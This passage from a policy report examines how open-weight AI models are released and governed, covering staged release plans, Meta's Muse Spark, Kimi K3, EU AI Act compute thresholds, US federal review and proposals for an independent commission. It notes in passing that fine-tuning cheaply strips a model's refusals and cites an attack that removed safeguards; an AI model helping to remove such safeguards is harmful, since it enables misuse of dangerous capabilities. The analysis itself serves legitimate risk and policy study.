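Thinking Machines expects this reasoning to stop working as its models approach the frontier. For those models, it proposes to widen access in stages, changing who can use the same model and how. A release could begin with a limited group sending requests to the company's servers, continue with monitored access for everyone, and eventually reach open weights. Hosted fine-tuning would come between the first stage and open weights.

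Each group would do something useful with its early access:

| Who gets access | Kind of access | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defenders | Requests and answers | Find weaknesses and repair systems before attackers have the model |
| Vetted defenders | Hosted fine-tuning | Build tools that detect or block attacks |
| Vetted safety researchers | The model's internals | Study how it fails and how dangerous it could become |
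| The public | Monitored use | Reveal patterns of misuse while the company can still respond |

Defenders have needed more than ordinary access to models before. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models that check whether content breaks a written policy.

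Under the plan, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports for each model, which might not be open weights. It could later release a model it had held back if society's defences improved. The company acknowledges that defenders need to use capable models to prepare, but that each expansion of access also gives more people a chance to misuse them. The stages also have to move quickly, or defenders will be learning from a model that other models have already surpassed.

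Thinking Machines leaves four hard questions for a more detailed framework, including what evidence should justify moving to the next stage of a release. A period of monitored use with no detected misuse is weaker evidence than it seems. A careful attacker who knows the company is watching has every reason to wait for the weights, so monitoring will mostly catch people who are careless or in a hurry.

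The company also has not settled how to treat uncertainty. "The most open option the evidence supports" could mean that it proceeds unless it finds a danger, or that it waits for positive evidence of safety. Under the first reading, a short, weak test would make a model more likely to pass. Under the second, a capable model might never pass, because tests are much better at finding dangers than at ruling them out.

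The company also has to decide which changes should lead it to pause a release. If a rival publishes an equally capable model, further delay prevents less harm. But a cheap new way to retrain models could suddenly make a release more dangerous, even if the weights stay the same.

The last question is how to measure whether the outside world is ready. In cybersecurity, one could track how many affected machines receive a fix within, say, 30 days. It is harder to think of a comparable figure for biological weapons, where readiness depends on vaccines, disease surveillance and the screening of DNA orders.

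Under this plan the developer still answers all four questions itself. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning, so it could profit from keeping a model at that stage longer than safety requires, in addition to the more common worry that commercial pressure will hurry a company towards release.

The company skipped these stages with Inkling and published the full weights on launch day, after giving its outside testers early access. Willison noted at the time that the company was holding back the weights of the smaller Inkling-Small until testing was complete. Inkling 2 Small, released in November, followed the plan more closely, with a closed launch first.

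### Kimi K3 and its launch before outside testing

Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the day after Inkling came out. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day Kimi K3 had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched ranking of models for building web interfaces.

The full weights seem to have followed somewhat later. In an undated post in *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*, the analyst Govrin says they came out that day and that K3 had already reached first place. If so, customers could use K3 for a time before they could download it, which is how a staged release begins. But staging protects people only if the developer is prepared to stop when the results are bad, and Moonshot is not known to have committed to that. The joint British and American evaluation came only after the launch.

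The Chinese government might have been able to stop Moonshot from releasing the weights of K3. According to The Wire China, Reuters had reported about a week before the launch that the Commerce Ministry was considering limits on foreign use of the country's best models and had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss them. One option was to ban public release altogether. Moonshot published K3 anyway, and there was no public sign that officials in Beijing objected.

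### Meta publishes Muse Spark 1.2

Meta launched the first Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says that, without safeguards, the model reached the "high risk" level for chemical and biological threats in the company's framework. Meta could not rule out that such a model would contribute substantially to a catastrophic attack. It therefore added refusals, detection of persistent malicious users and long-term monitoring of users' behaviour, and judged that these reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". The main decision-makers were the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who consulted the legal, policy and compliance teams.

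This reasoning depended on keeping the weights private. Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its tests because it assumed that users would have no access to the weights. Someone running the model on their own machine would also escape both kinds of monitoring.

By mid-August Meta was planning to release the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, as MacCarthy noted with some alarm. Meta released them on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open; PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that they are the same model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the company gave the model additional safety training, tested it for the most severe risks and found that it met the framework's thresholds for release.

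The announcement doesn't explain how an open version could meet those thresholds when the April model needed monitoring to meet them. Version 1.2 may be less capable in chemistry and biology, perhaps because Meta removed some of that knowledge. Meta may have changed its thresholds or how it applies them, or it may have counted refusals as a lasting safeguard. The last possibility would be worrying because fine-tuning removes refusals cheaply and, according to PyTorch, tools for further training were available on the day of release.

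When Meta introduced its safety reports, it promised that they would explain its deployment decisions and describe any limitations it was still working on. When it released Muse Spark Open, it published a model card with detailed results but said the full evaluation report would come later. This delay matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because nobody can reverse the release in response to criticism of the report.

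### What "no worse than what is already available" means

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both asked whether their models were more dangerous than those already available. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with named open models and with its own closed o3, and kept "High" capability as a separate ceiling. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with existing open-weight models and stated no ceiling. Under the policy DeepSeek published in December, a model that merely matches the strongest existing open-weight model in a risk area needs a committee's approval, even though such a result reassured Thinking Machines.

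The choice of comparison can decide the outcome. In April Meta gave Muse Spark and three unnamed open models some questions about the practical steps in acquiring, producing and using chemical and biological weapons. Higher scores mean more dangerous ability:

| Subject | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
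| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Muse Spark scores about 13 points higher than model A on chemical threats, the same on carrying out an attack, and lower on biology, so a developer could plausibly say it adds little to what was already available. It scores at least 21 points higher than either model B or model C on every subject. These comparisons hardly matter under Meta's fixed threshold, which made Muse Spark high risk before safeguards regardless of what else was available.

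These scores show how much freedom a developer has when it picks its own baseline, although Meta was not using them to justify publishing weights, and retraining could change any of them. Since Meta didn't name the open models, outsiders can't tell whether model A was widely used or whether a typical attacker would have chosen it.

The comparison also sets no fixed limit, because each more capable release raises the baseline. The effect is already large for hacking ability. No model in OpenAI's 2025 tests completed a simulated network attack unaided, and a downloadable model with GLM-5.3's abilities would have been far more capable than any model in that comparison. A developer that publishes an equally capable model today can truthfully say that it adds little. OpenAI's separate ceiling might still stop such a release, but the question Thinking Machines asked about Inkling would not prevent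 it.

### Whether developers still publish their strongest models

The largest American developers mostly do not release their models' weights. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, but by then it already had more capable models. On 2 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had launched version 1.3, its most capable model at the time, without deciding whether to publish the weights. By the time it released 1.2's weights, Meta had also launched the more advanced Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep closed.

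Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, has said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). But Mark Zuckerberg had recently suggested that competitors could create danger by keeping their most powerful models secret. Meta seems to have settled on publishing good models that are no longer its best. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss, which was weaker than its closed o3.

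Companies trying to catch up have more reason to publish their best work, since they have less of a lead to protect and openness wins them users. Mozilla found that the top four models in a ranking of general ability on 1 September were closed and the next four were open. Capelouto (2026) reports in *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* that several Western companies released open models in one week around the start of October. Kitson writes that the French company Mistral has released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, to challenge the Chinese developers.

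This pattern makes the standard "no worse than what is already available" look safer than it is. Companies behind the frontier pass easily because a stronger model usually exists. The standard would seriously constrain only a company whose open model was about to overtake the others, and that company would gain the most from choosing a baseline that favors it.

Chinese developers may not be free to make this choice for much longer. In August, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argued that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. Beijing announced draft export controls in October. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) saw a possible shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI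 (yet)* (2026) argued more calmly that Beijing was not shutting off the supply of open models but was making clear that it could.

So far the calmer view has held up better. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after the draft controls appeared, when the model was only about two months behind the best closed models in general ability. DeepSeek's new policy also allows it to publish models stronger than any existing open one if its own committee agrees.

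## What governments require of open-weight releases

DeepSeek's release committee answers to the company. Governments could overrule such committees, but few have written rules for doing so before a model's weights are public. The European Union has the most detailed binding rules. The US federal government has a voluntary review that reportedly excludes open-weight models. California and New York require large developers to publish safety information. China mainly regulates AI services offered to its public.

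### The European Union's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Under Article 53, these developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform the companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data.

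Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty and the duty to inform other companies. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its training data.

To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The Act doesn't require the training data or code, so many open-weight models can qualify even though they are not open-source in the traditional sense. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025 rule out licences that forbid commercial use or make very large companies ask for separate permission. Llama 2's licence would fail because it requires such permission, while the Apache 2.0 licence that Thinking Machines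 chose for Inkling would pass.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications).

### Whether Inkling crosses the threshold

A common approximation for the computation used to train a language model is

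training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

When a model processes a token during training, each active parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token.

Willison lists Inkling as having 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for any one token, and 45 trillion training tokens. This gives

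6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵,

about 11% above the threshold. Using all 975 billion parameters would give 2.6 × 10²⁶, but that would be a mistake, because most of them are idle at each step.

The larger model probably exceeds the threshold, but only by a small margin. Even if Thinking Machines rounded its figures up from 40.5 billion parameters and 44.5 trillion tokens, training would have taken about 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations. The approximation also leaves out some operations, and the token count may omit later training, which the Act counts towards the total. Inkling-Small has 12 billion active parameters. If it was trained on the same amount of data, its training took about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, so it would keep the exemption.

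A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed it or will cross it. The developer must also reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and test it, including with adversarial prompts. These duties apply to models offered in the EU, and the Commission's guidelines count posting a model's weights on a public download site as offering the model.

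Thinking Machines could contest the presumption that Inkling poses systemic risk, since the Act lets a developer argue that, in exceptional cases, its model poses none despite the computation used. It would have a reasonable case, because it said that Inkling wasn't the strongest model available, open or closed.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for developers, assumed that the systemic-risk rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models could soon meet the threshold for these rules, and they urged the Commission to update it or consider measures of capability instead.

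The amount of computation used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger, but a developer can estimate that amount before training begins. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists, so a threshold based only on capability would give regulators less warning.

### What the code of practice asks for

The chapter describes one way to meet the systemic-risk duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must still comply with the Act by other means.

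Under the chapter, a developer writes a safety framework that defines measurable levels of dangerous capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. Before release, it assesses the model against those levels, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something or attackers defeat the safeguards. It can release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This rule restricts dangerous releases, but the developer writes the criteria and decides whether the model meets them.

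Some of the requirements suit open-weight models well. Safeguards must be robust enough to attacks such as fine-tuning for the way the company plans to distribute the model. Refusal training alone would hardly meet that standard for a dangerous model with public weights. The chapter also lists staged release as an example of a safeguard.

The company must let independent evaluators study the most capable version of its model and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an established one. It generally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. METR had less freedom when it reviewed OpenAI's tests under a non-disclosure agreement.

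The company also writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must compare the model's risks with safeguards in place against its risks when testers have drawn out its full abilities, and include at least five random samples from each relevant test. Thinking Machines published no scores for Inkling's dangerous abilities. A report like this would give regulators much of that missing information, though the public might see only a summary.

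Other requirements work poorly once weights are public. The chapter tells companies to withdraw or recall a model if necessary, but a developer can't recall other people's copies. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents have a similar problem:

| Harm involving the model | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
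| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, but the developer of an open-weight model may never find out. Signatories also have to check sources such as police reports, news stories and research papers, which should help them discover visible harms more than hacking.

The timing of the Model Report is a bigger weakness. A company must submit the report by the day it releases the model. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it can submit a shorter interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later. Regulators can still demand changes to a closed model at that point, but people may have been downloading an open-weight model for three weeks, and changes would not reach the copies they already have.

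The chapter also requires companies to protect unreleased weights from theft, unless the model is less capable than one already available for download. The exception makes sense, since a thief could download the better model instead. But it means that one powerful release anywhere in the world can free companies from the duty to protect many weaker models.

People who modify an open-weight model mostly fall outside these duties. The Commission's guidelines treat them as new providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For Inkling, that threshold would be about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack, would take about 7.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. Someone could therefore remove Inkling's safeguards and publish the result without taking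 on a provider's duties, though other laws might still apply.

### European enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's power to fine their developers until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. This extension covers DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, but not OpenAI's gpt-oss, released three days after the duties began.

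The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Act doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing one.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for a company with turnover of up to €500 million, such as a start-up with little revenue. That is small compared with the cost of developing a leading model, and a company might risk the fine if publishing the weights would attract customers or investors.

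Enforcement also depends on staff who can assess technical reports quickly. The experts behind the European Commission's chapter called for its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and for a separate team to track new developments in AI. They praised the AI Office's staff but said there were too few of them and that urgent deadlines left nobody assigned to look ahead.

### From monitoring to voluntary review in the United States

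In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the Biden administration not to restrict open weights for now. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

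That advice was sensible given the evidence in 2024, when no downloadable model could build a complete cyberattack. But it only works if the government keeps monitoring and decides in advance what evidence would justify a different approach. CAISI does some of the monitoring, but it tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 only after their release.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs officials to design a different process, a voluntary review for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials and using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before they share it with other "trusted partners". They can also help choose those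 partners, who would use the model to make critical infrastructure more secure.

The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for publishing or releasing models. Its test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify under the order's wording.

CAISI's role is less clear because the order doesn't name it. The order gives the Commerce Department, acting through CAISI's parent institute, only a consulting role in designing the process. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI already has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release. The firm thought the new process might build on that work.

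On 4 August officials presented the finished framework to a group of companies but didn't publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Officials from across the administration would review the models. During a review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limited employee access.

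Critics doubt that the review is really voluntary. MacCarthy argues that companies know the government could impose export controls or other penalties if they don't cooperate. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calling the review a "de facto licensing regime". Such pressure could delay a release even if the government had no legal power to forbid it, but outsiders would struggle to tell when it had. Several bills before Congress would write federal oversight into law.

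### Why the American review leaves out open weights

The White House's AI vetting plan would not apply to open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The administration has not published its reasons, but observers have suggested several.

MacCarthy partly credits a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group, against restrictions on Chinese open models. He thinks it went too far, because opposing a ban on open models doesn't mean exempting them from safety reviews.

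Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration wants more American open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that officials seemed more worried about a few closed-model companies dominating AI than about Chinese competition.

Leaving out Chinese models also has a practical explanation, since the review relies on companies that want good relations with the US government. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the review was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. But this doesn't explain the exemption for American companies such as Meta, which took part in the August meeting and published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 two months later.

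MacCarthy's main objection is that publishing weights is a business decision and shouldn't excuse a company from reducing its model's risks. Some people reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. He answers that users can also get around a closed model's safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation. That is true, but a closed provider can at least shut down its fine-tuning service.

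The order calls for a test of hacking ability, which a model keeps when someone removes its refusals, so the result would be at least as useful for an open model as for a closed one. If the model did alarmingly well, the developer could let trusted partners use it before publishing the weights, as in Thinking Machines' plan for staged release. The government couldn't force a company to wait, but the company would have the warning while it could still act on it.

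The exemption is also unclear for staged releases, in which a model starts as a closed service and becomes open-weight later. Such a model could count as closed at the start, or as exempt because its developer plans to publish the weights. If the plan is enough, a company could avoid the review by promising to release them.

Nolan reports disagreement over whether the exemption helps open-weight developers. Companies trying to catch up with the leaders would face fewer obstacles, but customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Some companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the August preview, and that more than 25 organisations from the left and right later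 asked the White House to publish the framework.

The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering extending the review to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that an exempt model might face review later if its capabilities increased sharply. The June order's definition of a covered model doesn't mention open or closed weights, so officials could probably extend the review without a new order.

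The framework was still secret on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders therefore know about the exemption only from people who attended the briefings or heard about them, and can't check whether officials have since changed it. There may be good reasons to keep the hacking tests classified, but they don't justify withholding from developers which kinds of model the review covers.

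### California and New York

US states have gone further than the federal government in imposing legal duties. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that California and New York have both passed laws on frontier models.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights counts as deployment. Training Inkling took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a ninth of the law's threshold.

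Developers of covered models must publish basic information about each new model by the time they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law requires them to follow their own framework, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework forbade releasing a certain kind of model, releasing one would break the law. But the company writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

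SB 53 also limits what counts toward the baseline for marginal risk. A company assessing catastrophic risk can discount information that people could already get in similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. Information in a textbook is therefore part of the baseline, but information available only from another company's open-weight model isn't. This rule prevents a series of releases from raising the baseline for dangerous information, although it doesn't address abilities such as running a cyberattack.

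New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

California and New York both considered stronger rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature approved a similar ban in 2025, but later amendments removed it. Neither state's law now sets a level of danger above which a developer may not publish weights.

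### China's rules on public services

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to companies that offer services to the public in China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. Much of the assessment covers content the government prohibits, including political content, so passing it is weak evidence of whether someone abroad could use the model for hacking.

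The measures exempt research and development that doesn't involve a service for the Chinese public. Publishing weights alone therefore doesn't require registration, but a company that builds a public chatbot on those weights has to register it. Large developers such as DeepSeek also run public services, which gives officials leverage over them. The government can also pressure companies privately, and its draft export controls could give it more direct power over weights.

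### Which governments can stop a release

| Rules | What the developer must do | Power over an open-weight release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU, open-source models without systemic risk | Have a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary | Mainly fines and orders to comply |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Notify, test, reduce risks and report | The Commission can order a restriction or withdrawal |
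| US federal review | Nothing compulsory; open weights reportedly exempt | None under the order |
| California, models above 10²⁶ operations | Publish information; large developers follow their own framework | Penalties, but no advance veto |
| New York, from January 2027 | Similar duties for large developers | Penalties, but no advance veto |
| China, Interim Measures | Register certain public services | Can block a service; no registration duty for weights alone |

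The European Commission has the clearest legal power to intervene on safety grounds, but ordering a model's withdrawal would have little effect once people had downloaded the weights.

The notification rule gives the Commission a chance to act before a model is released. A developer usually knows how much computation it plans to use, so it may have to notify the Commission during training. The Commission could then ask how the developer plans to release the model and what testing it will do. But the Commission might not see the test results until release day, because the code doesn't require the Model Report before then.

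## Proposals for an independent body

Under current laws, a developer can usually publish a model's weights without anyone's permission. A commission could require permission, or at least make the developer show its evidence to someone else first. At one end of the range of proposals is a board that would recommend which researchers should get access, and at the other is a federal regulator that would have to approve every advanced model.

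### The case for a commission

Developers have so far judged their own releases, and outsiders have mostly just advised them. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that a regime that depends on who is chief executive isn't a safety regime. She points out that drug companies must run clinical trials under a Food and Drug Administration framework, and that AI has no equivalent.

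Developers also use different thresholds, so a model could pass one developer's test and fail another's. OpenAI asks whether a model reaches "High" capability, Meta has its own "high risk" level, and DeepSeek's policy is to compare a new model with the strongest existing open-weight one.

Even a careful developer can't stop a careless one. Suppose five developers each have an equally dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

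1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

If five developers each have a similarly dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, at least one will publish 41% of the time. The caution of the others then achieves little, because attackers need to download only one model. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. A single reviewer with the same error rate, deciding once for all five models, would allow publication 10% of the time. A board of five such reviewers voting by majority would do so less than 1% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but their mistakes would often coincide because they would all read the same test reports.

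A safe model is more likely to be released if the five developers decide separately than if a single reviewer decides. If the developers and the reviewer each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, all five developers would withhold it only once in 100,000 cases, whereas the reviewer would do so once in ten. A commission therefore makes more sense for models that could cause a catastrophe than for models whose worst likely effect is more spam.

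### The case against

Reviews take time, and most models are probably harmless. In the invented example of a two-month delay, a model gave the public 10 units of benefit a month and a serious danger did 1,000 units of harm. Suppose a commission delays 20 models a year by a month each to review them, one of them is dangerous, and the tests catch 80% of dangers. The public gives up 200 units of benefit to avoid an expected loss of 800. If the commission has to review 200 models to find the same dangerous one, the public gives up 2,000 units to avoid the same expected loss. A commission that covers too many models can therefore do more harm than good even if its tests work well.

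Large companies can also afford reviews more easily. A $5 million review would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion and 10% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. The cost is especially hard on open-weight developers, who may earn little from each model because anyone can host it.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

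The events of June 2026 suggest that the government can interfere with AI models even without a commission. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that US export controls led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models temporarily, while OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies called the government's moves excessive. A commission with published rules and a right of appeal might interfere less than officials who improvise. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, disagrees, and described the push for government approval of models as part of America "tying itself in knots" while Chinese developers caught up.

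### Advice and testing without a veto

The mildest designs leave the final decision with the developer. In 2022 Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and Rob Reich of Stanford University proposed a review board in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*. A developer would announce which models it was willing to share. Researchers would then apply, explaining what they wanted to study, what access they needed and how they would manage the risks. The board would review each application and make a recommendation, which the developer could reject.

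This board would be most useful when a developer shares weights only with vetted users. Critics of the company would have a fairer chance of access than if the company alone chose the users, and the board's recommendations would build up a set of precedents. But the board would review only researchers' applications, so a developer could still release weights to everybody without its involvement.

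Hatheway proposes a network of independent research institutes at universities and non-profits that would test models before and after release and publish their methods and results. Governments and philanthropists would fund them, partly with money redirected from existing technology subsidies. She notes that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, so the institutes would compete for scarce researchers and computing power. Even METR, which she praises, receives computing credits from the laboratories it works with.

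Once an open-weight model was public, the institutes could test it without asking anyone's permission. They would need the developer's cooperation to test it earlier, when the results could still change the decision on whether to release it. Hatheway says organisations without a relationship with the laboratories often can't get full access.

CAISI already has such relationships, but they are voluntary. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI has called for a stronger CAISI, and one version of that idea would expand its testing but leave release decisions to the developer. A June 2026 draft law, the Great American AI Act (GAAIA), shows what expansion might cost. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, it would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from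 2027 to 2029, along with additional funding. CAISI would have written voluntary guidelines, evaluated models and licensed private assessors. That is a large budget for a testing body, but a single leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

Even without a veto, an expanded CAISI could influence releases. If it published an alarming result before a launch, a developer that released the model anyway would have to explain why to customers, investors and possibly a court. That pressure would be weaker if CAISI had to keep the result secret, and weakest on a company with little reputation to lose.

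### Regulators modelled on Wall Street

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokerage firms fund FINRA, which regulates them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In Hassabis's proposal, a board of independent technical experts would oversee reviews of frontier models, and the federal government would oversee the body. The body would work with government agencies and national laboratories to develop tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats. Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power.

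The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, explains that companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for deploying a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

A thirty-day delay is a fairly small burden when a model might be very dangerous. In the delay example with a 5% chance of danger, the wait is worthwhile if the tests catch more than a fifth of the dangers. But a reviewer that had to retrain models for worst-case testing would struggle to do so for several companies in the same month.

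Days after Hassabis published his plan, news emerged that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar one. Claims Journal reports that it would create an independent regulator answering to the SEC, and that Wall Street and the AI industry would help set the standards. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. The administration had not made clear how the regulator would be funded, which assessments would be required or what the SEC would do. The SEC's role is puzzling because OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held at the time and publishing model weights has little to do with selling securities.

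The companies then began planning their own body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. They planned to go ahead without it and launch by early 2027.

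The proposed body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its planners had not set out any enforcement powers. If it has power only over its members, its harshest penalty would be expulsion. The threat of expulsion might matter to a company whose customers or insurers insist on certification, but it would matter much less to an open-weight developer that gives its models away and never joined.

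The three founders mainly sell access to closed models, although OpenAI and Google have also published weights. A standard that required developers to monitor every user would be easy for them to meet and would rule out open weights. The founders might never write such a standard, but a body that set rules for open-weight models would be more credible if open-weight developers had seats on it.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose a division of labour that addresses part of this problem. One body would define "safe" and "tested", another would build testing tools, and a third would evaluate models. Only money from outside the industry would fund the definitions, while AI companies would fund shared testing tools, perhaps through the engineering group MLCommons. Under this scheme, the three companies could usefully pay for the Standards Authority's computers but should not pay for the work of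 writing its rules.

An independent body would also face a problem that financial regulators don't have. Its early access to every laboratory's models would make it an attractive target for spies, and some of its findings would themselves be national security secrets. If it blocked an open-weight release because of a classified finding, the developer's supporters would have no way to check whether the danger was real. The body could keep the details secret but publish the threshold and the general type of danger, which would at least let people see which rule it had applied.

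### Audits under the Joint Commitment

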